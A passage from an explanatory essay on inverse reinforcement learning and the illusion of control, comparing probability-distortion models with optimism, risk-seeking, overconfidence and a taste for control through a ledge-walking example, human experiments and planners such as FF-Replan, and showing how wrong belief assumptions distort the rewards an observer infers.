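In a lottery with 100 tickets and one prize, a person with n = 2 thinks each ticket has about one chance in 9,800 of winning. They have no favourite ticket and no reason to care whether they chose their own. They would sell it for almost nothing, whereas people who had chosen their tickets in Langer's experiment wanted more than four times as much as those who had not.

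The same thing happens with a useless button. If the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not the person presses it, n = 2 gives a believed probability of 90% in both cases, so the believed ΔP is still zero.

A slip formula can do better, because intentions can differ where probabilities don't. Suppose people press the button to turn the light on, and hold back to keep it off. Pressing then has a slip probability of 0.25, and holding back has one of 0.75. If the person halves both, they believe the light comes on 87.5% of the time when they press and 37.5% when they don't, and ΔP has gone from 0 to 0.5. In general, if the person multiplies both slip probabilities by k:

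believed ΔP = 1 − k (1 − true ΔP)

Under this formula, the person believes they have a fixed share of the control they actually lack. This produces an illusion of control, but it doesn't match these experiments, in which people overestimate their control mainly when the light comes on often. The formula gives a believed ΔP of 0.5 whether the light comes on 25% or 75% of the time.

The slip formula has a similarly mixed record with the lottery. If choosing a ticket counts as an attempt to win, its slip probability is 0.99, and a person who believes it is 0.98 thinks they have doubled their chances. Someone who was handed a ticket did not attempt anything, so they keep the true odds. This difference between the two groups matches Langer's conclusion, but Klusowski and colleagues failed to find it. The formula also doesn't describe the minority who thought one box luckier than another. Shrinking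 every box's slip probability by the same amount leaves the boxes equal, so the observer would need a separate number for each box.

A prior belief in control comes closest to reproducing the button results. Suppose a person starts with ten imaginary trials of pressing, nine of them with the light on, and ten of not pressing, one with the light on. They then press on 36 of 40 real trials, and the light comes on three-quarters of the time whether or not they press. They now believe the light comes on 36/46 = 78% of the time after a press and 4/14 = 29% of the time without one, so their believed ΔP is 0.50. If the light came on only a quarter of the time, their believed ΔP would be 0.25. If they had pressed on only 20 of the 40 trials, it would be 0.27 in either case. The illusion persists because they rarely check what happens when they do nothing. As in people, it is stronger when the light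 comes on more often.

### Near ties and certain outcomes

The power formula also gives strange results when actions do make a difference. Suppose a walker can cross a ledge with a pole or without one. The chance of success is 0.60 with the pole and 0.55 without it, so the pole gives a small amount of control.

| n | Believed chance with pole | Believed chance without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
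| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At n = 5, the walker thinks the pole is three times as useful as it is. At n = 20, which is supposed to represent a stronger illusion of control, they think it hardly matters. Success is the most likely outcome with or without the pole, so as n grows, the walker's estimates of both chances of success approach 1 and the difference between them vanishes. An observer who saw this walker leave the pole behind might conclude that they dislike carrying it.

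The result reverses on a slightly harder ledge, where the chance of success is 0.55 with the pole and 0.45 without it. The most likely outcome is now success with the pole and a fall without it. The believed difference therefore grows from 0.10 to 0.46 at n = 5 and 0.96 at n = 20, where the walker thinks the pole almost entirely determines whether they fall.

The power formula has no effect when nothing in the world is random, because every probability is then 0 or 1, and raising 0 or 1 to a power doesn't change it. If a light is always on, no exponent can model a person who thinks they are keeping it on. Yet people can misjudge their control in a predictable world. Hong and colleagues also ran simulations in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, whose physics are deterministic. They gave the simulated player a false belief about how much the craft accelerates for each unit of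 engine power. A player who overestimates this acceleration overestimates their control, but has no mistaken belief about chance.

The power formula therefore represents a belief in determinism. As n increases, the person becomes surer that each action will have its most likely result. If those results differ between actions, this amounts to believing that one's choices decide what happens, but if they are all the same, it amounts to believing that one's choices don't matter. Huys and colleagues note the same problem in their own model, which also equates control with predictability. They call this idea "too simple", because a person whose actions all led to the same certain outcome would have very little control, and say they adopted it for mathematical convenience. The problem is easy to miss in a grid, because away from the walls each direction most often leads to a different square.

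## Telling the bias apart from optimism, risk-seeking and a taste for control

A person who walks the ledge 60 times in 100 behaves as if their chance of reaching the goal were 0.815 instead of 0.7. The power formula gives that belief when n is 1.75. But optimists, risk-seekers, people too sure of their footing and people who like outcomes to depend on them could all walk the ledge just as often.

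Anyone who wants to help needs to know why a person takes the ledge. At the true odds the ledge is worth −0.2 and the safe path 1, so someone who takes the ledge because of a false belief loses 1.2 each time by their own standards. A guide who steered them to the safe path would help them. But if the person knows the odds and being in control adds 1.6 to what the ledge is worth to them, the ledge is worth 1.4, and the same guide would leave them 0.4 worse off. An observer inferring what someone wants should therefore correct for mistaken beliefs but include preferences in the reward function.

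### Optimism

Optimists overestimate the chance of outcomes they like. Chan and colleagues model this by multiplying each outcome's probability by the exponential of its value, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1:

P̂(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) exp(ω [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ])

The constant ω is zero for an accurate person, positive for an optimist and negative for a pessimist. The goal and the fall differ by 14 at the fork, so the formula multiplies the odds of reaching the goal by exp(14ω). An ω of about 0.045 raises the believed chance from 0.7 to 0.815.

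Swapping the payoffs separates the optimist from someone who follows the power formula. Suppose the fall now ends in a pleasant lake and is worth 4, while reaching the far end is worth −10. The true chance of a fall is still 0.3. The optimist now puts it at 0.45, because falling has become the good outcome, but the power formula still gives 0.185. If the safe path is worth −5, the optimist takes the ledge on 78% of walks, the person following the power formula on 8%, and someone with accurate beliefs on 31%.

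An optimist's beliefs also depend on the size of the stakes. If every payoff at the original fork doubles, the optimist's believed chance of reaching the goal rises from 0.815 to 0.89, while the chance given by the power formula stays the same. An estimate of ω therefore means little without the scale of the rewards. In Chan and colleagues' grid of ice and holes, an optimist with ω = 3.16 heads past a hole towards the larger of two rewards, in places where a rational person would move away from the hole whichever reward was larger. At the fork, the same ω would multiply the optimist's believed odds of reaching the goal by more than 10¹⁹.

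Optimism also makes inference slower. An observer can apply the power formula once, before considering any rewards, but an optimist's beliefs depend on the rewards, so the observer has to recompute them for every candidate reward function. V also appears in the optimist's beliefs, not only in the plan.

### Risk-seeking

A risk-seeker knows the odds and likes the gamble anyway. The usual way to model this is to replace each reward r with a function of it, u(r), and leave the probabilities alone:

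Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ u(r(s, a, s′)) + γ V(s′) ]

Chan and colleagues use a version based on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. A gain of r counts as log(1 + r), and a loss of r counts as −c log(1 + r). A person with c = 0.04 barely minds losses. They value the safe path at 0.69, the goal at 1.61 and the fall at −0.10, and they walk the ledge 60% of the time.

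Chan and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to planning normally with a different reward function. The right reward to infer depends on what the −10 was supposed to measure, which an observer can't tell from behaviour at the fork. If it is money, a person who doesn't mind losing it has an unusual preference, and −0.10 is the right number to infer. If it is how much the person will suffer after the fall, inferring −0.10 is wrong because they are neglecting a real harm to themselves.

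Risk-sensitive IRL tries to learn people's attitudes to risk along with their rewards. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) had ten people in a driving simulator follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. With a minute of training data per person, their model predicted the driving better than one that treated drivers as indifferent to risk, especially when a collision was possible.

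The people in this model judge a gamble by something other than its average outcome. One example is conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst half. On the ledge, the worst half consists of all the falls, which have probability 0.3, and enough successes to make up the other 0.2. The average is (0.3 × (−10) + 0.2 × 4) / 0.5 = −4.4. A person who averaged over all outcomes, but wrongly believed that the chance of a fall was 0.6, would also get −4.4.

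Singh and colleagues use a theorem that every risk attitude in the family they consider is equivalent to taking an ordinary average under the worst of some set of distorted probabilities. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the whole approach as assuming that people act on subjectively distorted distributions. So the line between an attitude to risk and a false belief is less clear than the formula with u(r) suggests.

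Their range of risk attitudes runs from indifference to extreme caution, so it doesn't include our ledge-walker. The opposite range, from indifference to extreme risk-seeking, would include that person. Someone who ignores the worst 14% of outcomes and averages the rest acts as if the chance of reaching the goal were 0.815. An observer who allowed only for caution would have to explain this person's walks by inferring different rewards.

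One way to rule out u(r) is to offer options that lead to the same two outcomes and differ only in their probabilities. Anybody who prefers the goal to the fall should then choose the path they think is more likely to reach the goal, however they feel about risk. Singh and colleagues give the example of the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 in an unknown mixture. People prefer to draw from the first urn when red wins $10, and also when black does. No function of the money can explain this, because the prize is the same for both urns.

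### Weighting probabilities

Prospect theory has another part, which Chan and colleagues' version leaves out. People choose as though some probabilities were larger or smaller than they are. *Prefrontal mechanisms combining rewards and beliefs in human decision-making* gives a standard formula for this:

log [ P̃ / (1 − P̃) ] = η log [ P / (1 − P) ] + (1 − η) log [ P₀ / (1 − P₀) ]

P is the true probability, P̃ is the distorted one, and P₀ is the probability at which the two agree. If P₀ is one half, the last term is zero and the equation reduces to the power formula for two outcomes, with η in place of n. A person who weights probabilities with η = 1.75 will therefore act at the fork exactly like a person with an illusion of control and n = 1.75. The only difference is that the person who weights probabilities may correctly report that the probability is 0.7.

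In practice η is usually below 1. According to *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, people in many kinds of task typically overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. *Dissecting Bayes* found a similar pattern when people saw a sample of points and estimated the probability that a new one would land in a given interval. They overestimated it for small and medium intervals. A person with η = 0.5 would put the chance of crossing the ledge safely at 0.604 and walk it only 7% of the time, so ordinary probability weighting makes the 60% harder to explain.

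Rare outcomes show the difference. If the ledge led to the goal only 5% of the time, a person with η = 0.5 would act as if the chance were 19%, and a person with η = 1.75 as if it were 0.6%. The first might try the ledge for a large enough prize, as people buy lottery tickets, and the second would hardly ever try it.

The direction may reverse when people learn the odds through their own movements. Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009), in *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task*, gave the same people lotteries in the usual form and mathematically equivalent ones that depended on a movement. In the movement lotteries, people underweighted small probabilities and overweighted large ones, as Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013) report in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*. The power formula produces this pattern when n is above 1.

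It isn't clear that control was responsible. In the movement lotteries, unlike the described ones, the outcome depended on the person's own action and people had to judge the odds from experience. Limited experience can make rare events seem rarer than they are, without any bias about control. Someone who makes ten attempts at something that goes wrong 5% of the time has a 60% chance of never seeing it go wrong.

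Not every movement experiment finds the reversal. *Threat affects risk preferences in movement decision making* tested arm movements and whole-body leaning, and people overweighted small probabilities in both. In the leaning task, they did so even more when they stood higher above the ground, which fits with being more careful about mistakes. Leaning at a height is much more like walking a ledge than pointing at a screen is, so this result counts against assuming an n above 1 for our walker.

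### Overconfidence in skill

Someone may understand the ledge perfectly and overrate their own balance. Suppose a walker's sideways error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and they fall if they stray further than w from the middle. Then:

P(success) = 2Φ(w/σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of success is 0.7 when w is 1.04σ. A person who thinks their σ is 22% smaller than it really is will put the chance at 0.815.

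This is a version of the shrunken slip probability, and it differs from the power formula when failure is more likely than success. On a narrower ledge where the true chance of success is 30%, the overconfident walker expects to succeed 38% of the time, while the power formula with n = 1.75 gives 19%.

Evidence that people misjudge their own movements is mixed. *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging* describes an experiment in which people pointed quickly at a target that overlapped a penalty area. They aimed almost exactly where they should have, given how much their movements varied, which suggests they knew how accurate they were.

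Near-perfect results are weak evidence of accurate beliefs. Zhang and colleagues simulated someone who was seriously wrong about their own errors, imagining them spread evenly over a circle instead of concentrated in the middle. This person would still have won 97% of the maximum in the pointing task.

Their own experiment was more sensitive. After 18 people had practised hitting targets under time pressure, the researchers showed them pairs of targets, each with a rectangle and a circle, and asked which was easier to hit. Every hit earned the same reward, so attitudes to risk could not affect the choice. Probability weighting could not affect it either, because even a distorted probability is larger for the easier target.

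Eight of the 18 people seemed to compare only the targets' areas, as if their movements were far less accurate than they were. Of the other ten, four underestimated how much their movements varied, two overestimated it and four were about right. Most of the ten also assumed that their errors were equally large in every direction, when vertical errors were larger. A model in which everyone is overconfident would have fitted about four of the 18.

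### A taste for control

Some people prefer an outcome to depend on them, even if that makes a good result less likely. *Belief elicitation when more than money matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2022) represents this preference as a bonus, c, that a person gets when they win through their own performance. On the ledge, the bonus adds 0.7c to the expected reward, and a c of 2.3 gives the 60% even though the person's beliefs are accurate.

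To measure a taste for control, an experimenter has to know what people believe. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) asked people to estimate their chance of answering a quiz question correctly, and a partner's chance of answering a different one. People then chose which of the two answers to bet on. The prize was the same for both bets, so attitudes to risk again could not affect the choice.

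People with accurate beliefs who wanted only money would have bet on themselves half the time, because each question was equally likely to be their own or their partner's. Given the beliefs people reported, those who wanted only money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. People actually did so 64.9% of the time. Overconfidence can explain the increase from 50% to 56.4%, but not the further increase to 64.9%, which Owens and colleagues call the control premium. On average, people gave up 8 to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

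Owens and colleagues' 2012 working paper shows that people were less willing to bet on themselves when doing so meant giving up more expected winnings. When their estimates of their own and their partner's chances of success were more than 20 percentage points apart, they almost always made the likelier bet. When the estimates were within 10 points, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8% their beliefs implied. The most common premium for control was zero, and a few people preferred to bet on their partner.

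The weak point is the measurement of belief. Owens and colleagues used a common method in which a person reports a probability p, and a computer draws a random number x between 0 and 1. If x is below p, the person wins the prize if they perform well. Otherwise, they win it with probability x. Anyone who cares only about money does best by reporting their true belief, b. But if winning through one's own performance is worth an extra share c of the prize, the expected payoff is:

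p b (1 + c) + (1 − p²) / 2

This is largest at p = b(1 + c), so a taste for control leads people to report too high a chance.

Benoît and colleagues tested this with 610 students, who reported their chance of finishing in the top half on a logic quiz. For one group, the alternative to betting on the quiz was a random draw, as usual. For the other, the alternative depended on their own performance too, in an earlier memory task, so a higher report no longer gave them more control. The average report was 64.2% in the first group and 54.5% in the second. The true average must be about 50%, so roughly two-thirds of the apparent overconfidence came from people's wish to bet on themselves or to say good things about themselves.

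Owens and colleagues may therefore have underestimated the control premium in their experiment. A person who inflates their reported belief by exactly as much as they value control will always seem to choose the likelier bet, so they will appear overconfident, with no taste for control. But the error may be modest, because when Benoît and colleagues tried questions from that experiment, the usual method raised reports by only 3 percentage points.

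*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) avoids asking about beliefs. One player could run a project, choosing how much effort to pay for, or hand it over to a second player. The effort set the chance of success, so an effort of 60 meant a 60% chance. The first player named the lowest effort from the second player at which they would hand over the project. At that effort, keeping the project and handing it over should be equally attractive, and each amounts to a lottery with known odds. Later, the same people priced both lotteries, with no mention of who had made the decisions.

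If control had no value of its own, the two prices would be equal. On average, people valued the lottery from giving up the project 16.7% more than the one from keeping it, so they had accepted a worse lottery to stay in charge. This premium roughly doubled when the stakes doubled. The team also checked for an illusion of control by offering to let people pay to roll the dice that decided their winnings. Of those asked, 91% would pay nothing, and those who paid more for the dice did not place a higher value on running the project.

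False beliefs and a taste for control can also occur together. Sloof and von Siemens (2014), in *Illusion of Control and the Pursuit of Authority*, had 138 people try two tasks, adding numbers and counting letters. Nearly everyone preferred adding. Each person then had to repeat one of the tasks, determined by a choice between "Task A" and "Task B", but nobody knew which label stood for which task. People could pay up to 50 cents to choose themselves rather than let another participant choose.

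About a quarter of participants believed they were more likely than the other participant to pick the task they wanted. They offered 26 cents on average, compared with 16 cents for everyone else. But people who correctly put both chances at 50% still offered 15 cents, which a false belief about the odds can't explain. Sloof and von Siemens estimate that illusory beliefs account for at least 44% of what people offered.

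Benoît and colleagues list this study among those in which a taste for control could distort the measure of belief. Somebody who knew their chance was 50% and inflated it by 18%, the average in the logic quiz, would report 59% and count as having an illusion of control. Reported belief and payment might then be correlated partly because both measure the same taste. But more than half of the participants reported exactly 50% for both chances, and many of them were willing to pay for control, so the taste does not always inflate reports.

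### Five people at one fork

An observer who can change the situation has a better chance of separating these explanations than one who only watches. The next table gives predictions for five people who all walk the original ledge 60% of the time. In the first test, the chance of reaching the goal is 0.5 and the goal is worth 12, so the ledge and the safe path are equally good on average. The second test uses the original payoffs and odds, but a machine carries the person along the ledge.

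| Explanation | Believed chance on the original ledge | Ledge chosen at even odds | Ledge chosen with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power formula, n = 1.75 | 0.815 | 50% | 60% |
| Optimism, ω = 0.045 | 0.815 | 99% | 60% |
| Risk-seeking, c = 0.04 | 0.70 | 63% | 60% |
| Overconfidence in skill, σ 22% too small | 0.815 | 92% | 23% |
| Taste for control, c = 2.3 | 0.70 | 76% | 23% |

The even-odds test works because the power formula leaves a probability of one half unchanged, while under each of the other explanations the person still favours the ledge. Having a machine do the walking removes the person's own performance, which doesn't change the choice of an optimist or a risk-seeker. It doesn't change the power formula's prediction either, which is odd for a model of the illusion of control. If a person stopped taking the ledge once the machine did the walking, that would be evidence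 against the power formula, even if the person had an illusion of control.

The two tests together give a different pair of numbers for each person, though some pairs are close. Telling 50% from 63% with reasonable confidence takes a hundred walks or more. Real people may also combine several of these traits, as Sloof and von Siemens' participants seem to have, and the observer then needs more situations to separate them. For a similar purpose, Chen and colleagues' algorithm chooses situations likely to reveal what the observer does not yet know about a person's attitude to risk.

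Asking people what they believe seems quicker, but it may not separate the false beliefs in the table from the preferences. A person who knows that the chance of reaching the goal is 0.7, but inflates it by 18% because they like being in control, will report 0.83. That is slightly higher than the 0.815 that an honest person with a false belief would report. To avoid this problem, the observer could use the procedure from Benoît and colleagues' second group, in which people choose between two bets that both depend on their own performance.

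## How the bias changes what a person plans to do

Suppose now that the person at the fork has no unusual preferences, only an illusion of control. If they believe that the ledge leads to the goal with probability q, it seems to be worth:

Q̂(ledge) = 4q − 10(1 − q) = 14q − 10

The safe path is worth 1, so the two paths look equally good when q = 11/14, or about 0.786. The power formula gives this value of q when n = 1.53. A person who always took the better-looking path would avoid the ledge at any smaller n, as someone with accurate beliefs would, and take it at any larger n.

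Boltzmann noise makes the change gradual. At q = 0.9, the ledge seems worth 2.6, and a person with β = 1 takes it on 83% of walks. They expect to earn 2.33 per walk on average but earn almost exactly 0. Someone with the same β and accurate beliefs takes the ledge on 23% of walks and earns 0.72 on average.

An error of 0.2 in the probability matters this much because the goal and the fall are so far apart in value. With p for the true chance of success:

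Q̂ − Q = (q − p) × (value after success − value after a slip) = 0.2 × 14 = 2.8

### Several steps in a row

If the person has to cross several ledges to reach the goal, the error compounds. In this table, each ledge has a true chance of success of 0.7 and a believed chance of 0.9. A fall is worth −10 and ends the walk, and the person cannot turn back. The last two columns show how much the goal must be worth, ignoring discounting, for the route to look better than the safe path.

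| Ledges | True chance | Believed chance | Goal needed, accurate beliefs | Goal needed, biased beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 12.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 55 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 379 | 22 |

The biased person overestimates their chance of crossing one ledge by a factor of 1.3, and of crossing five by a factor of 3.5. They would try to cross five ledges for a goal worth 10 because they expect to gain 1.8 on average, when in fact they would lose 6.6 on average.

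This preference for distant goals can look like patience. Suppose a fall ends the walk and is worth 0. A goal worth g that takes k successful steps then has an expected discounted value of (γp)ᵏg, so overestimating p has the same effect as a larger discount factor. Someone with γ = 0.7 who believes that each step succeeds 90% of the time will choose between near and far goals the same way as someone with γ = 0.9 who correctly believes that each step succeeds 70% of the time. In the grids of Hong and colleagues, people who underestimate the chance of slipping likewise head for the distant goal instead of the closer, safer waypoint.

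### Precautions and advice

Insurance and fallback plans help only after a slip, so their value is the probability of a slip times the loss they prevent. For someone who has to cross the ledge, where the chance of a fall is 0.3, insurance that pays 10 after a fall is worth 3. If they think the chance is 0.1, they value it at 1 and will turn it down at a price of 2. A rope that lets them return to the safe path after a fall is worth 3.3, but they value it at 1.1.

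Safety margins reduce the chance of a slip. A handrail that cuts it from 0.3 to 0.1 is worth 14 × 0.2 = 2.8. A person whose n is 2.59, which gives the believed chance of 0.9, thinks the handrail cuts the risk from 0.1 to 0.003, so it seems worth only 1.35. But under the power formula, people can also overestimate the benefit of a precaution when success and failure are about equally likely, as the walking pole example showed.

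The bias can make people value information too much or too little. Suppose a guide can tell in advance whether a crossing would succeed. Someone planning to take the safe path gains 3 whenever the guide says the ledge will hold, so the advice seems to be worth 3q. Someone planning to take the ledge avoids a loss of 11 whenever the guide warns them off, so the advice seems to be worth 11(1 − q). With accurate beliefs, it is worth 2.1. Its perceived value peaks at 2.36 at the flip point, where the person is undecided between the two paths, and falls to 1.1 at q = 0.9. A mild illusion of control therefore makes people overvalue the advice, and they undervalue it only when q is above about 0.81.

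### When the bias doesn't show

If a fall were worth 0 instead of −10, the ledge would be worth 2.8 but would seem worth 3.6 to a biased person. Both values are higher than the safe path's, so a person who always chooses the option they think is better takes the ledge whether or not they are biased. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it 86% of the time with accurate beliefs and 93% of the time with biased ones. That difference is weak evidence of bias if the observer doesn't know β, because an unbiased person with β = 1.44 would also take the ledge 93% of the time.

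The bias also has little effect if the person can recover from a slip. Suppose the ledge is replaced with a slippery staircase, where each attempt subtracts 0.1 from the reward and a slip only puts the person back at the bottom. Someone who keeps trying needs 1/0.7 = 1.43 attempts on average, but a biased person expects to need 1.11. The stairs are worth 3.86, and a biased person thinks they are worth 3.89, so biased and unbiased people both choose them about 95% of the time.

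Walking along the ledge is therefore stronger evidence of bias than choosing the staircase. A biased person is 3.6 times more likely than an unbiased one to walk along the ledge once, but only 1.2 times more likely to choose the staircase a hundred times in a row.

Being able to try again hides the bias only if each attempt will probably succeed. On a staircase where 10% of attempts succeed, a person with n = 2.59 expects to need about 300 attempts, when the true average is 10. They will give up even though reaching the top is worth 3 to them, and an observer could conclude that they don't care about reaching it.

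### Programs that ignore chance

AI researchers have built planners that behave like an extreme version of the biased person. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that turns an uncertain problem into a certain one, which is called determinisation. The program uses an ordinary planner to find a plan, follows it until something unexpected happens, then replans from there. One version keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, as the power formula does when n goes to infinity. The program won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty in 2004, although most of its rivals took the probabilities into account.

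In their report on the competition, Younes, Littman and colleagues attributed this success mainly to the problems, many of which were ordinary planning problems with some random failures added. Two driving problems show how much it matters whether the driver can recover from a failure. In both, every drive carries a small risk of a puncture. In one problem, a driver without a spare tyre can phone for help at a cost, and FF-Replan reached the destination in all 30 trials. In the other, no help is available, so the driver should take the route that has spare tyres along it. FF-Replan succeeded in only 7 of 30 trials, while one rival succeeded in all 30. FF-Replan's plans included no punctures, so it did not favour the route with spares.

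Another version of FF-Replan treats every possible outcome as something the planner can choose. On the ledge, this would amount to choosing not to fall. This version would value the ledge at 4 even if it led to the goal only one time in ten. The version that keeps only the most likely outcome would then predict a certain fall. Yoon and colleagues tested both versions on a travel problem in which each action had a very small chance of taking effect, so the traveller had to keep repeating it. The version that chooses its outcomes succeeded in all 30 trials. The other never succeeded, because the most likely outcome of each action was that nothing would happen.

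Yoon and colleagues also ran FF-Replan on the problems from the 2006 competition, where it did better overall than every official entrant. Five of the nine problem types contained dead ends, situations from which the goal can't be reached, and FF-Replan still came first in three of them. One reason was that many of these problems could be solved without much care to avoid the dead ends.

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems do punish this kind of planning. They called them "probabilistically interesting". *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises their conditions:

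- There is more than one path to the goal.
- The planner's choices affect which path it follows.
- At some point on the way, one action is more likely than another to lead to a dead end, though both leave some chance of reaching the goal.

In one example, a person is stuck on a roof after their ladder has fallen. If they call for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. If they climb down alone, they have a 40% chance of a fatal fall. Climbing down is the shorter plan and will probably work, so a planner that considers only the most likely outcomes chooses it. A planner that looks for the shortest plan as if it could choose the outcomes of its actions also chooses to climb down.

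A third method gives each outcome a penalty of −log p, so unlikely outcomes add more to a plan's total penalty. Climbing down then has a penalty of 0.51 and calling for help has none, which leads to the right choice. But this method counts only the most likely way a plan can succeed. It would rank a plan that can succeed in only one way, with a 60% chance, above a plan that can succeed in two ways, each with a 40% chance, even though the second plan works 80% of the time.

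A problem that these programs fail on may still not reveal a milder bias. With n = 2.59, the person on the roof believes that climbing down is safe 74% of the time. They still expect a 26% chance of death, so they would call for help, as an unbiased person would.

Recoverable mistakes can also be serious. In the Canadian traveller's problem, a driver finds out whether a road is blocked only on reaching it. The most common approach is to follow the shortest route that might be open, however likely it is to be blocked. *High-Quality Policies for the Canadian Traveler’s Problem* shows that this can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, so even a driver who can always turn back may face a very long detour.

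### How people plan under uncertainty

Some evidence suggests that people also ignore chance when they plan. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* (Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues, 2026), 100 people moved down a branching tree of treasure chests worth 1 to 9 points, choosing left or right at each branch. The computer reversed each choice with a probability between 0 and 50%. Models that planned as if no choices would be reversed predicted people's choices better than models that calculated expected values.

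The researchers told these people the probability of a reversal and had them confirm the level before each block of games. They seem to have known the odds but left them out of their plans. An observer inferring their rewards would still need to model the probabilities they planned with, but a guide who told them the odds would give them no new information.

People also became less sensitive to differences in value as reversals became more common, and they spent less time on their first choice. Lei and colleagues interpret this as saving effort when planning is less useful. For a single choice, however, lower sensitivity can lead to the same behaviour as planning with accurate beliefs. A 25% chance of a reversal halves the true difference in value between left and right, so someone who allows for it and has β = 1 chooses like someone who ignores it and has β = 0.5. The observer can tell them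 apart only from choices that depend on later steps, or from cases where people have no control. When outcomes were completely random, people still favoured chests with higher numbers, which expected-value models did not predict.

Planning mistakes also lost people few points in this task. Suppose going left leads to a choice between chests worth 8 and 1 points, and going right leads to two chests worth 6 each. Someone who ignores reversals always goes left. This is correct when the chance of a reversal is 25%, because the left side is then worth 6.25 points on average. At 37.5% it is worth only 5.4, so going right is better. But the first choice may also be reversed, so choosing left lowers the person's average score by just 0.16 points. The experiment therefore gives little indication of whether people would ignore a 30% chance of falling off a ledge.

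In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (Sass, Gönner and colleagues, 2025), 107 people planned three moves of a spaceship between planets that added or used up fuel. One kind of move was reliable, while the other, a jump, reached its target 90% of the time in some rounds and 50% in others, and otherwise landed on a planet next to the target. People seemed to ignore the less likely landings, which reduces the number of branches to consider from 64 to 8. In simulations, this shortcut did not reduce performance when jumps were 90% reliable, and it achieved 89% of the best possible performance when they were 50% reliable.

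But people also valued a jump less when it was less reliable. Sass and colleagues' model multiplies the jump's value by 1 / (1 + κ(1 − p)/p), where κ measures how much the person dislikes uncertainty. At the fork, someone who ignored the fall would value the ledge at 4, but with κ above 7 they would reduce this to less than 1 and take the safe path. So a person can leave a danger out of their plan and still be cautious. An observer who modelled only the tendency to ignore the danger would predict too many walks along the ledge.

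*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* describes a way the brain might plan that also starts by assuming control. The planner first works out what would be best if it could determine every outcome, then chooses the available actions that come closest. At the fork, a planner with full control would reach the goal, and only the ledge ever leads there.

Other results suggest that people can plan well despite uncertainty. In *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (2017), after six blocks of training, 79 of 87 people across three experiments found the best path through a grid with random outcomes. One proposed explanation is that people make planning errors when they read about the odds, but not when they learn them from experience. The spaceship experiment doesn't fully fit this explanation, because its participants also learned the odds through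 practice and still seemed to ignore the less likely landings. Finding the best path also rules out an illusion of control only if someone with the illusion would have taken a different path.

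## What a wrong assumption about control does to the inferred reward

An observer can be wrong about control in two opposite ways. They can assume the person's beliefs are accurate when the person has an illusion of control, or they can use a method that assumes an illusion when the person has none. One of the most influential IRL methods assumes this illusion whenever actions have uncertain results.

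### Mistaking a belief for a preference

Take again the person who believes that the ledge leads to the goal with probability 0.9 instead of 0.7, and so values it at 2.6 and takes it on 83% of walks. An observer who assumes accurate beliefs, and knows that the safe path is worth 1 and β is 1, will conclude that the ledge is worth 2.6 at the true odds. With g for the goal and f for the fall:

0.7g + 0.3f = 2.6

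If the observer knows that the goal is worth 4, the equation gives f = −0.67 instead of −10. If they know that the fall is worth −10, it gives g = 8 instead of 4.

The same calculation works for any true chance of success p and believed chance q:

inferred f = g − (g − f) × (1 − q) / (1 − p)

inferred g = f + (g − f) × q / p

The true difference in reward between the goal and the fall is 14. An observer who is unsure about the reward for falling infers a difference a third as large, because the person thinks a slip is a third as likely as it is. An observer who is unsure about the reward for the goal infers a difference of 18. If the person believed their chance of reaching the goal was 0.95, the first observer would infer that falling is worth 1.67 to them, which is better than the safe path.

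More data makes the observer more confident in the wrong estimate. The standard error of the inferred f falls from about 0.9 after 100 walks to about 0.09 after 10,000, but the estimate settles on −0.67. A Bayesian observer does no better, for example if they start out believing that the goal is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8. The person being observed takes the ledge exactly as often as someone with accurate beliefs and a goal worth 8. After ten walks, eight of them along the ledge, the observer will be 99.9% sure that the goal is worth 8.

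The estimate is further off when the route crosses several ledges. To this person, a route over five ledges to a goal worth 10 seemed worth 1.8. An observer who knows that a fall is worth −10 will infer that the goal is worth about 60.

If the person underestimates their control, the mistake goes the other way. Someone with a sharpening exponent of 0.5 believes the chance of crossing one ledge is 0.604, and the observer infers that a fall is worth −14.5 to that person.

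### An assistant that repeats the mistake

Suppose an assistant uses one of these estimates to choose paths for the person who believed 0.9. The assistant knows the true odds and makes no random errors. The table shows what it would calculate for the original ledge and for a worse one, where only half the crossings succeed. The last column gives the chance of success above which it would prefer a ledge to the safe path.

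| Reward function | Ledge with 0.7 chance | Ledge with 0.5 chance | Takes the ledge above |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: goal 4, fall −10 | −0.2 | −3 | 0.79 |
| Goal known, fall inferred as −0.67 | 2.6 | 1.67 | 0.36 |
| Fall known, goal inferred as 8 | 2.6 | −1 | 0.61 |

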